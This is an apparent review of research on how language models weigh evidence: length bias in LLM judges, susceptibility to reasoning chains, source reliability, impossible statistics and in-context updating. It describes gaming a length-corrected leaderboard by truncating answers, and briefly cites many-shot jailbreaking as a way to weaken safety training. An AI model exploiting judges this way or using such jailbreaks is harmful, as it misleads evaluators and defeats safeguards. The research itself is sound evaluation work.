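AlpacaEval is a public ranking of language models based on 805 instructions. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate is its average probability of being preferred. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression, which adds up influences on the log-odds of winning:

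log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the judge responds to length for that model, and the difference is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Because tanh levels off at 1, extra length has little effect once an answer is already much longer than its rival. Dubois and colleagues correct the win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities.

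Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which is a 59% chance of winning. At two standard deviations, the chance is 64%. Without the length term, it is 40%, so this model is favored only because its answer is longer.

The correction made the ranking much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

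Hu and colleagues' objection applies here too. The regression has no term for information, so setting the length term to zero also removes any credit a longer answer earned by giving more information. The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that the judge had favored longer answers more than people do. But the voters may also be biased toward length, so the match doesn't show how much length should count.

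Someone who knows the formula can also exploit it. Dubois and colleagues shortened most answers in a set from GPT-4 to a few characters, so that bad answers were always short and the regression attributed their losses to length. The altered set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Matching lengths avoids the need for a formula. In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length, so a model can still win by fitting more useful information into the same space. With this method, training the TÜLU 2 models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation) still raised their win rates, but by less than on the original AlpacaEval. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The correct answers average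 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so favouring longer answers gives a judge no overall advantage. Matching makes a comparison fairer, but it can't measure a judge's length bias because it removes the difference in length needed to detect it.

### When the judge can read the reasoning

An answer can also become longer by including the reasoning behind it. Good reasoning is evidence for an answer, so a judge should sometimes change its verdict after reading the reasoning. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges whether answers by Qwen3-8B were correct, first showing only the answer and then adding the model's reasoning. On 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, 23.2% of the answers were right. The table shows the percentages of wrong answers and of right answers that each judge misjudged, without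 and with the reasoning.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The first three judges accepted many more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. Qwen3-8B was 1.7 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one without the reasoning, but only 1.1 times as likely with it, so its approval was almost worthless as evidence that an answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it saw the reasoning, with its ratio rising from 3.2 to 7.4, but it also became much stricter and rejected nearly half of the right answers.

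On easy questions, a judge's accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 94% of the answers were right. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6% because it then accepted 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12.

When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B, every judge, including the stronger ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looked more plausible even when it was wrong. None of the judges wrote out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, and doing so might have helped.

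These comparisons add reasoning and length together, so we can't tell which of the two persuaded the weak judges. Tu and colleagues came closer to separating them in a further experiment, where they added four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Of the answers tested, 44.8% were right. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted.

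| Judge | Original reasoning | Statements at the start | Statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The extra text made all four judges less willing to accept an answer, so reasoning does not persuade them just by being longer. Its coherence matters more, though judges can overreact to that too. When the reasoning included an irrelevant fact about the Earth's orbit, DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every answer, right or wrong, even though such a fact gives little reason to doubt an answer to another question.

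## Can models recognise strong evidence, and do they use what they recognise?

A judge that accepts a bad argument may have missed the flaw, or it may have noticed the flaw and given it no weight. Fixing the first problem requires a more capable judge, but different instructions may be enough to fix the second. Researchers tell these cases apart by asking a model about the evidence directly and then, in a separate conversation, asking it for a decision that depends on that evidence.

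### Rating arguments as people rate them

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested whether models can recognise argument quality, using 1,271 arguments about 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments for logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to settle the disagreement). Twelve open-weight models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, made the same comparisons, answering A, B or Tie.

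The best of them, Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt, agreed with the crowdworkers on 52.9% of pairs. Random answers would agree on 35.8%, and the most common answer, given every time, would agree on about 47%. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for the model, which usually counts as moderate agreement. But kappa should be about 0 for answers that ignore the arguments, and the study reports 0.286 for random answers and about 0.43 for the constant answer. Its kappa values therefore overstate the models' agreement with the crowdworkers.

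The rankings are more informative. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that argument A beats argument B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), and finds the strengths γ that best fit all the comparisons. Llama-70B's ranking had a correlation of 0.477 with the crowdworkers' ranking, compared with 0.121 for the constant answer. The correlation was nearly the same for all three kinds of quality, so the model judged logic about as well as persuasive style. Only one person compared each pair, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed, and 53% could be close to the best possible score or far below it.

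*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had better human data. Fifteen crowd annotators had rated each of 631 opening speeches, about 600 words long, from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. Annotators agreed little with one another (kappa 0.24), but averaging fifteen ratings removes much of the noise. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and those averages, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.66 for GPT-4.1, 0.64 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-72B, but only 0.53 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Some models agreed with individual annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

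The speeches varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, while others came from older automatic systems such as GPT-2. One GPT-2 speech proposes a fuel tax "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". Strong judge models were harsher than people on the weak speeches. Qwen2.5-72B and people both gave the expert speeches an average of about 4, but Qwen2.5-72B gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

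Five of the strongest judges then rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the expert debaters. Nobody collected human ratings of these new speeches. GPT-4.1's speeches have paragraphs, three arguments and a summary, whereas the experts' speeches are transcripts of live speaking, so the judges may have rewarded tidy structure more than better reasons.

Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, likewise found that models were about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones, and that several models' combined predictions were better than people's. But all three studies measure an argument's strength by what ordinary readers thought of it, and this measure has the same weakness as Petty and Cacioppo's definition of a strong argument.

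### Relevance, references and tone

A model's assessment of a text can also be a poor predictor of whether the text changes its answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one page for each side, in both orders, and recorded which page its answer agreed with. A page's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models based on Llama 2 or similar, all now several generations old.

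Wan and colleagues then edited the pages. Beginning a page with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the page in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered it. They conclude that the models relied too much on relevance and ignored features that people use to judge credibility.

Ignoring the references is defensible, because a language model added them to existing pages, and citations added that way are hardly new evidence. Responding to the opening sentence is harder to defend, because it did not change the page's content. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each page was, the ratings had little correlation with the win rates.

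### Knowing which source is reliable

Zhang, Jiang and Lu measured this gap in October 2026 with 500 invented scenarios and 13 models (*What Counts as Evidence?*). In the central test, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where something is. One source's earlier reports were correct 7 times out of 8, and the other's 4 times out of 8. The model says which source has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it supports. The researchers then swap the two records, leave everything else the same and ask again.

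A source that is right 7 times out of 8 adds ln 7 = 1.95 to the log-odds of what it reports, and one that is right half the time adds nothing. Swapping the records should move the log-odds by 3.9 and reverse the choice, unless something else in the scenario strongly favours one side. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct, because these scenarios don't establish which side is right.

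Other versions of the scenarios vary the number and source of the reports. The first repeats a report, the next has another speaker pass it on, and the last gives that speaker a separate original observation. The table shows results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Apart from the first column, the figures are changes in the models' choices in percentage points, and a minus sign means a change in the opposite direction.

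| Model | Named the better source | Records swapped | Report repeated | Another speaker, same origin | Separate origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

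All six models identified the better source. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time the records were swapped, and Qwen3.8-27B never did. Qwen3.8-27B might have become less confident without changing its choice. Even so, only a very strong consideration could outweigh a record of 7 out of 8 in every scenario, and the scenarios were designed not to contain one.

Failure to recognise the better source doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, the effect of the swap was still 0.7 points. However, the model often got the details of the records wrong. When both sources had the same record, it never recognised that they were equal, and it recalled both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. GPT-6 Sol recognised equal records 99% of the time.

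The results on whether models notice that reports share an origin are more encouraging. Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded when a report was merely repeated but responded strongly to a separate observation, which is roughly what the additive standard requires. The small models that Liu and colleagues tested gave copies of a passage most of the weight they gave different passages, but those prompts, unlike the ones here, did not show which passages shared an origin. Repetition alone still moved two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 by +17 points and GPT-6 Sol by −23.

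The order of the reports mattered too, although it carries no information here. Qwen3.5-27B was 44 points more likely to support a report when it came second than when it came first. For GPT-6 Sol, the difference was 0.2 points.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

To test whether a prompt can teach a model to use a source's record, Zhang and colleagues added different texts to the scenarios. One was irrelevant filler, another restated the relevant facts in prose, and another set out the same facts by source. The last also included a general rule for weighing evidence that favoured neither answer. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices shifted across all 500 scenarios when the sources' records were swapped.

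| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts, arranged by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Arranged facts and a weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts that were already in the prompt made Qwen3.5-27B respond to them in about a quarter of the scenarios, and the rule had a larger effect. Arranging the facts by source made no clear difference. These models had the facts and could identify the better source, but they needed a reminder that the facts mattered. A similar reminder helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants.

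The reminder did not work on every model. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of swapping the records never rose above 0.6 points, although the rule made the model respond more to separate origins (58.2 points, up from 36.2). In Qwen3.5-27B, even the irrelevant text reduced the effect of report order from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so part of any improvement from a longer prompt may be unrelated to the content of the added text.

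The models followed the rule about what to take into account, but their stronger response isn't necessarily more accurate. Strong models also followed Shao and colleagues' instruction to count each source once, and it made their answers worse. This experiment has no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show whether 65 points is too little or too much.

### Statistics that cannot be true

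In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice impossible numbers and discount them. The model reads a workplace message thread in which four sources estimate a quantity, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps, and then gives its own estimate. One source, an analyst, describes a sensible method. In some versions the analyst adds valid statistics, and in others the analyst adds statistics that the method could not have produced.

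For example, the analyst reports that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, but the reported one is 0.06 points wide. In a scenario about advertising, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the smallest p-value the method can give is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The third scenario, about disease prevalence, includes a correlation of 0.97 between measurements too unreliable to correlate above roughly 0.75.

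The researchers measured the analyst's influence by how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources towards the analyst's:

influence = (model's estimate − others' average) / (analyst's estimate − others' average)

If the others average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, the model has moved 27 of the 33 points towards the analyst, so the analyst's influence is 0.82. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, valid statistics increased this influence beyond what the method alone produced. Impossible statistics, which should not have increased it at all, produced about 74% of the same increase, averaged over six models and the three scenarios.

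The average combines scenarios in which the models recognised the flaw at very different rates. When asked to review the analyst's claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of them identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 20% of the time. None of them caught the impossible p-value in more than 23% of reviews, so its influence on their estimates mainly reflects a failure to recognise the flaw. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific error.

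The next table shows how much of the four sources' combined influence on the model's estimate came from the analyst. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%. Each cell lists the analyst's share with no statistics, then with valid ones, then with impossible ones.

| Model | Customer retention (impossible interval) | Disease prevalence (impossible correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60%, 72%, 60% | 74%, 75%, 84% |
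| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44%, 66%, 44% | 76%, 84%, 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35%, 48%, 43% | 51%, 62%, 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45%, 62%, 46% | 61%, 69%, 76% |
| Qwen 32B | 33%, 44%, 40% | 55%, 63%, 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35%, 65%, 51% | 74%, 90%, 95% |

On customer retention, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 correctly gave the impossible interval almost exactly the same weight as no statistics. On disease prevalence, every model gave the impossible correlation more weight than a valid one. Opus had identified this flaw in 96% of its reviews, so it clearly failed to use something it could recognise. A correlation of 0.97 would be excellent evidence if it were real, and it takes some knowledge of the field to see that it can't be. The three stronger models seem to discount a number that is obviously absurd, but not one they would have to check.

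Models sometimes noticed a flaw but did not act on it. In the retention scenario, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those. In one case, Sonnet decided to give the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI" and settled on an estimate close to the analyst's.

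Pradhan and Goley also tried prompts. A general request to think critically changed little. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for reduced Opus's trust in impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 on the influence scale, but it also reduced trust in valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. The checklist did help the models discriminate. The gap between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, and it widened in the other four models as well. The paper's description of the effect as blanket scepticism therefore seems too harsh. In practice, though, nobody would know in advance which errors to list.

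The researchers looked for the missing knowledge in the internal activations of the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to separate valid numbers from impossible ones. When the model read the claim alone, the probes separated the two well, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When the same claim appeared among four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, but probes for whether the method was suitable still scored 0.83 and 0.92. So when several sources compete, these two models' activations still seem to encode whether a passage reads like competent analysis, but no longer whether its numbers are possible. The probes for valid numbers were less general than their scores suggest. Those trained on the disease scenario got the other scenarios exactly backwards, which the scoring counts as success.

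### Two papers from one trial

A flaw can also lie in how two sound pieces of evidence relate to each other, as when GPT-5.5 counted a second report of one trial as independent support. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* uses cases from real trials, including one about erenumab, a migraine drug. The model first reads the main report of the STRIVE trial, then either a later analysis of the same patients or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. Only the ARISE report is independent confirmation.

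In each of the first three such cases, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all ten direct comparisons, yet marked the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all five attempts to combine the evidence. It correctly treated an exact repeat of a report as adding nothing, so it wasn't simply counting documents. Apparently, a new title, new authors and a new outcome were enough for it to treat the same trial as a new one.

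GPT-5.5 stopped making the error when instructed to group the evidence by trial. In two further cases, the instruction reduced its errors from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the error in every attempt even with the instruction. In one case, Qwen3-4B was told outright that the new paper came from the same trial and still marked it as independent.

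The evidence is thin, because repeating one prompt shows that an answer is stable but not that it would recur with other drugs, and only five of the 14 medical topics tested this error in isolation. Wrongly marking a paper as independent is also a narrower mistake than reaching the wrong conclusion, since a later analysis can legitimately add detail and the treatment may well work. The mistake would matter most in a review that reports how many trials support a treatment.

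### How much weight a model gives its own view

The experiments so far compare sources with one another. A model often also has a view of its own before it reads anything, and under Bayes' rule that view should keep its full weight when new evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a law for what happens in practice. Suppose that a model gives each possible answer *y* the probability q(y) before it reads a suggestion *e*. Its probability afterwards is

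p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^w × exp[φ(y)]

Here φ is the boost that the suggestion gives to the suggested answer, and it is 0 for the others. In log-odds the law is easier to read:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + φ

With *w* = 1 this is Bayes' rule. If *w* is below 1, the model discounts its own earlier view whenever someone suggests an answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose the model starts 90% confident in 127 against 137, which is log-odds of 2.20, and the report is worth 1.5 in log-odds in favour of 137. A Bayesian ends at 2.20 − 1.5 = 0.70 and still gives 127 a probability of 67%. With *w* = 0.4, the model ends at 0.4 × 2.20 − 1.5 = −0.62, gives 127 a probability of only 35%, and answers 137.

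To measure *w*, Kawada and Kellis recorded the token probability of many wrong answers to each arithmetic problem before suggesting any of them. They then suggested each one and checked how strongly the final log-odds depended on the initial ones. In nine open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower when the suggestion came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than from a user (0.30 to 0.85).

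A weight below 1 on the first impression can be reasonable. The problems were hard for the models, and on most of them the wrong answer a model rated most likely had a higher initial probability than the correct one. A model whose first impressions are overconfident ought to discount them. But this doesn't explain why the same first impression should count for less when the suggestion comes from a tool. A tool's greater reliability should be reflected in φ, the weight of the suggestion, and doesn't give the model a reason to trust its own earlier work less.

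The boost φ was also large, between 7 and 36 on the log-odds scale. Some of this is justified, because a source that reports a specific number, when a mistake could have produced many others, provides much more evidence than a source that only says yes or no. If the source is right 95% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong values, the correct boost is 2.94 + ln(100), or about 7.5. Most of the measured range is above 7.5.

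Wrong suggestions are most likely to mislead a model when they match errors it already tends to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and comparable wrong answers 6% of the time. This is not irrational, because a Bayesian would also more readily accept an answer it already half believed, but it makes a second copy of the same model a poor check on the first. The effect of a wrong suggestion also depends on how good the model is at the problem. A wrong answer close to the correct one reduced accuracy to 41% on problems the models always solved unaided, but raised it from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved, presumably because it put them near the right number.

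### Adopting an answer the model has rejected

Kawada and Kellis also asked the models, in a separate conversation, whether each suggested answer was valid. Some of the problems asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A model can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one at a time, which is much easier than finding a solution. Yet twelve models each gave as their answer between 93% and 100% of the suggested invalid solutions that they had rejected when asked to check them. On problems about reading frames in DNA, Llama-3.1-70B did so for 99.4% of the invalid solutions it had rejected.

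When asked for an answer, these models evidently don't run the check they are capable of. Many of them would otherwise have invented their own solution, which would often have been wrong too, so adopting a bad suggestion may have lowered their accuracy less than the percentages imply. The failure to check is still a serious problem for anyone who takes a model's acceptance of a result as a sign that the model has verified it.

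Experiments on the models' internals support the same conclusion, though not in every model. A probe could read the verdict on a suggestion from Llama's activations, but artificially strengthening or weakening that signal hardly changed Llama's answer. The same intervention did change Gemma's answers. All twelve models have downloadable weights, so these results don't show how the strongest closed models of late 2026 behave. GPT-6 Sol's perfect record on swapped sources suggests that some of them are far better at using what they recognise when they decide.

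Under the law, each new message discounts everything before it, so two messages for the same answer have less than twice the effect of one. Starting from even odds, with *w* = 0.4 and a boost of 2 per message, the log-odds are 2 after one message and 0.4 × 2 + 2 = 2.8 after two, and they can never exceed 3.33. Independent messages should bring them to 4 after two and 6 after three, while copies should leave them at 2. A model that follows the law therefore gives copies too much weight and independent reports too little, and it gives the most recent message more weight than an equally good earlier one. In tests with two messages, Kawada and Kellis found both the less-than-double effect and the extra weight on the later message.

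## How do beliefs change as examples and evidence pile up in a prompt?

Kawada and Kellis gave their models one or two suggestions, but many prompts contain far more material. A user might paste in fifty customer complaints already sorted by topic and ask the model to sort the next one. The model picks up the pattern without any change to its trained parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Although the examples aren't arguments, we can ask of them, as we did of reports, whether the model responds to what each one shows or to how many there are.

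One account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this account, a model learns many kinds of task in training, and each example in the prompt is evidence about which one the prompt calls for. Xie and colleagues derived this result in 2022 for an ideal predictor trained on a particular kind of artificial text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result depends on assumptions about that text and doesn't show that models treat ordinary prompts this way.

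Small networks trained from scratch give the account some support. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on simple tasks, such as estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. The networks' predictions resembled those of either a Bayesian observer who considers only the urns that appeared in training or one who considers every possible urn. More varied training made the predictions more like the second observer's, though with longer training a network could switch back to the first.

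### A formula for accumulating examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, carry the account over to full-size language models. They give the probability that a model shows some behaviour after *N* examples of it as

probability = σ(b + γN^(1−α)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The expression in the first brackets is the log-odds of the behaviour, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The starting bias *b* is the log-odds with no examples, γ is the strength of each example, and α, between 0 and 1, discounts the number of examples. If α is 0, every example adds the same amount γ, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence. If α is above 0, each example adds less than the one before.

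For example, a model might at first be unlikely to adopt a belief (b = −4), with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the examples contribute the square root of their number.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour | Added by the last example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | – |
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 0.06 |

The behaviour reaches 50% when the examples exactly cancel the starting bias, which happens at

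N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here the midpoint is 4² = 16 examples. Doubling γ to 2 moves it to 2² = 4, so doubling the strength of each example has the same effect as quadrupling the number of examples. For a Bayesian with α = 0, it would have the same effect as only doubling the number.

A model that follows this curve can give a few examples too much weight and many examples too little. Suppose each example in the table should add 0.25 to the log-odds. Four examples should then add 1, but the model adds 2. Sixteen should add 4, which is what the model adds. Sixty-four should add 16, but the model adds only 8.

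Why later examples should count for less is an open question. Bigelow and colleagues included α because earlier studies had found that the effect of examples follows a power law, changing in proportion to a fixed power of their number. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, interpret the same term as "diminishing returns from correlated observations", which would make it a discount for redundancy. But it would be the wrong discount for reports with a shared origin, because their total weight has a ceiling while N^(1−α) grows without limit. By this formula, enough examples will overcome any starting bias, even if one person wrote them all. The law that Kawada and Kellis propose does imply a ceiling. They tested it on pairs of messages, and Bigelow and colleagues tested theirs on up to 128 examples, so it isn't clear which law would hold for a long series of arguments.

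### How well the curve fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas that models rarely adopt by default, such as a moral nihilist. The examples were yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted the persona, and they measured the token probability of the fitting answer to a new question. They also varied activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. In the formula, steering shifts the starting bias *b*.

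The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tends to show, such as openness. Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona, while the smaller models often needed more.

These correlations are impressive but show less than they seem to. The researchers fitted the curve at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others, but did not test it on a persona or model left out of the fitting. They also fitted averages over a hundred random prompts, and report that the formula describes single prompts less well. For the question of strength against volume, the main gap is that γ was fitted afterwards, and nobody varied the strength of the examples to check that γ changed to match. The closest thing to such a test is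 the narcissistic persona, for which Llama-3.1-8B needed more examples and also responded less to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this persona's examples may carry a weaker signal.

The number of examples in a prompt can by itself change a model's behaviour. Research on many-shot jailbreaking in 2024 found that a large number of examples can weaken a model's safety training, and that the effect grows as a power law in the number of examples.

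A rising curve could also come from a model copying patterns from earlier in the prompt, which is simpler than inference. Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B long strings of nouns in which each noun was a neighbour of the previous one on a hidden map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring of sixteen. The model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring. They take this as a sign of inference, because a Bayesian would start out more sceptical of the more complicated map. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so a model that copied the connections it had seen would also need more text for the grid.

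Their better evidence comes from prompts that mixed the two maps equally. The model's activations represented each map separately, whereas simple copying should have produced a blend. They conclude that copying and inference operate together. If so, a model may give an answer more often after many examples partly because the answer is common in the prompt, regardless of how strong the examples are as evidence.

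### Does it matter whether the examples are right?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), an early and much-cited paper, found that adding correctly labelled examples to a prompt improved performance a great deal, but replacing their labels with random ones reduced it only slightly. This suggested that models were not responding to the strength of the evidence, since an example with a wrong label is poor evidence about a task and should teach them less.

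Later work narrowed this finding. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varies widely with the experimental set-up, and that model size and the wordiness of the prompt strongly influence how well a model tolerates wrong labels. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that when examples were chosen to resemble the question, random labels caused a significant drop in performance on almost all the datasets. A careful reader would behave in roughly the same way, because a label is stronger evidence when its example closely resembles the question.

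The original result is also easier to defend than it first appears. A model that can already tell a positive review from a negative one needs the examples mainly to show what the task is and how to answer, and wrongly labelled examples still show that. The derivation by Bigelow and colleagues implies something similar. In it, the evidence for an unusual labelling scheme over the usual one is

γN^(−α) × (labels that fit the unusual scheme − labels that fit the usual one)

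With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, sixteen examples with reversed labels add 4 to the log-odds of the reversed scheme. If twelve are reversed and four are normal, they add only 2. Random labels in a task with two options split about evenly and add nothing, so the model is left with what it already knew. This prediction about mixed labels is untested, because every label in the experiments fitted the target.

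Enough examples with consistently wrong labels can override what a model learned in training, as Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2024. Bigelow and colleagues reused one of their tasks, in which the model classifies sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples swap the meanings of the labels. Llama-3.1-8B learned the swapped labels, though this took many more examples than the personas did. The formula predicted its answers well, with a correlation of 0.96. Adopting the swapped labels is the right response, since their consistency is good evidence that the user wants them.

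### Are the updates the right size?

The formula describes how a model's answers move but not how far they should move. Imran and colleagues compared each model's shift in log-odds with the shift expected from its own probabilities, and found that every model moved too little. The table gives some of their results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the actual shifts were exactly proportional to the expected ones, and a gradient of 1 would mean that they were also the right size on average.

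| Model | Correlation | Gradient | Shifts in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3, 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Consistency, measured by the correlation in the second column, rose steadily with model size. Across all the models, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The gradients stayed below 0.5. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found that the gradient was lowest where the evidence was very improbable text. The expected shift depends on the model's probability for an exact phrase, which reflects wording as well as meaning, and a sensible reader would discount the part that comes from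 wording. Random error in the expected shifts would also lower the gradient. A gradient of 0.48 is therefore weak evidence that the model updates by half the proper amount.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors in both directions. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters and chat training, on evidence that arrives over a conversation. In the simplest task, the model sees a hundred flips of a biased coin one at a time and predicts the next. A Bayesian who starts with no view about the coin gives heads a probability of

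(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, the Bayesian estimate from a uniform prior is a 74.5% chance of heads. All the models' estimates tended to move in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100%.

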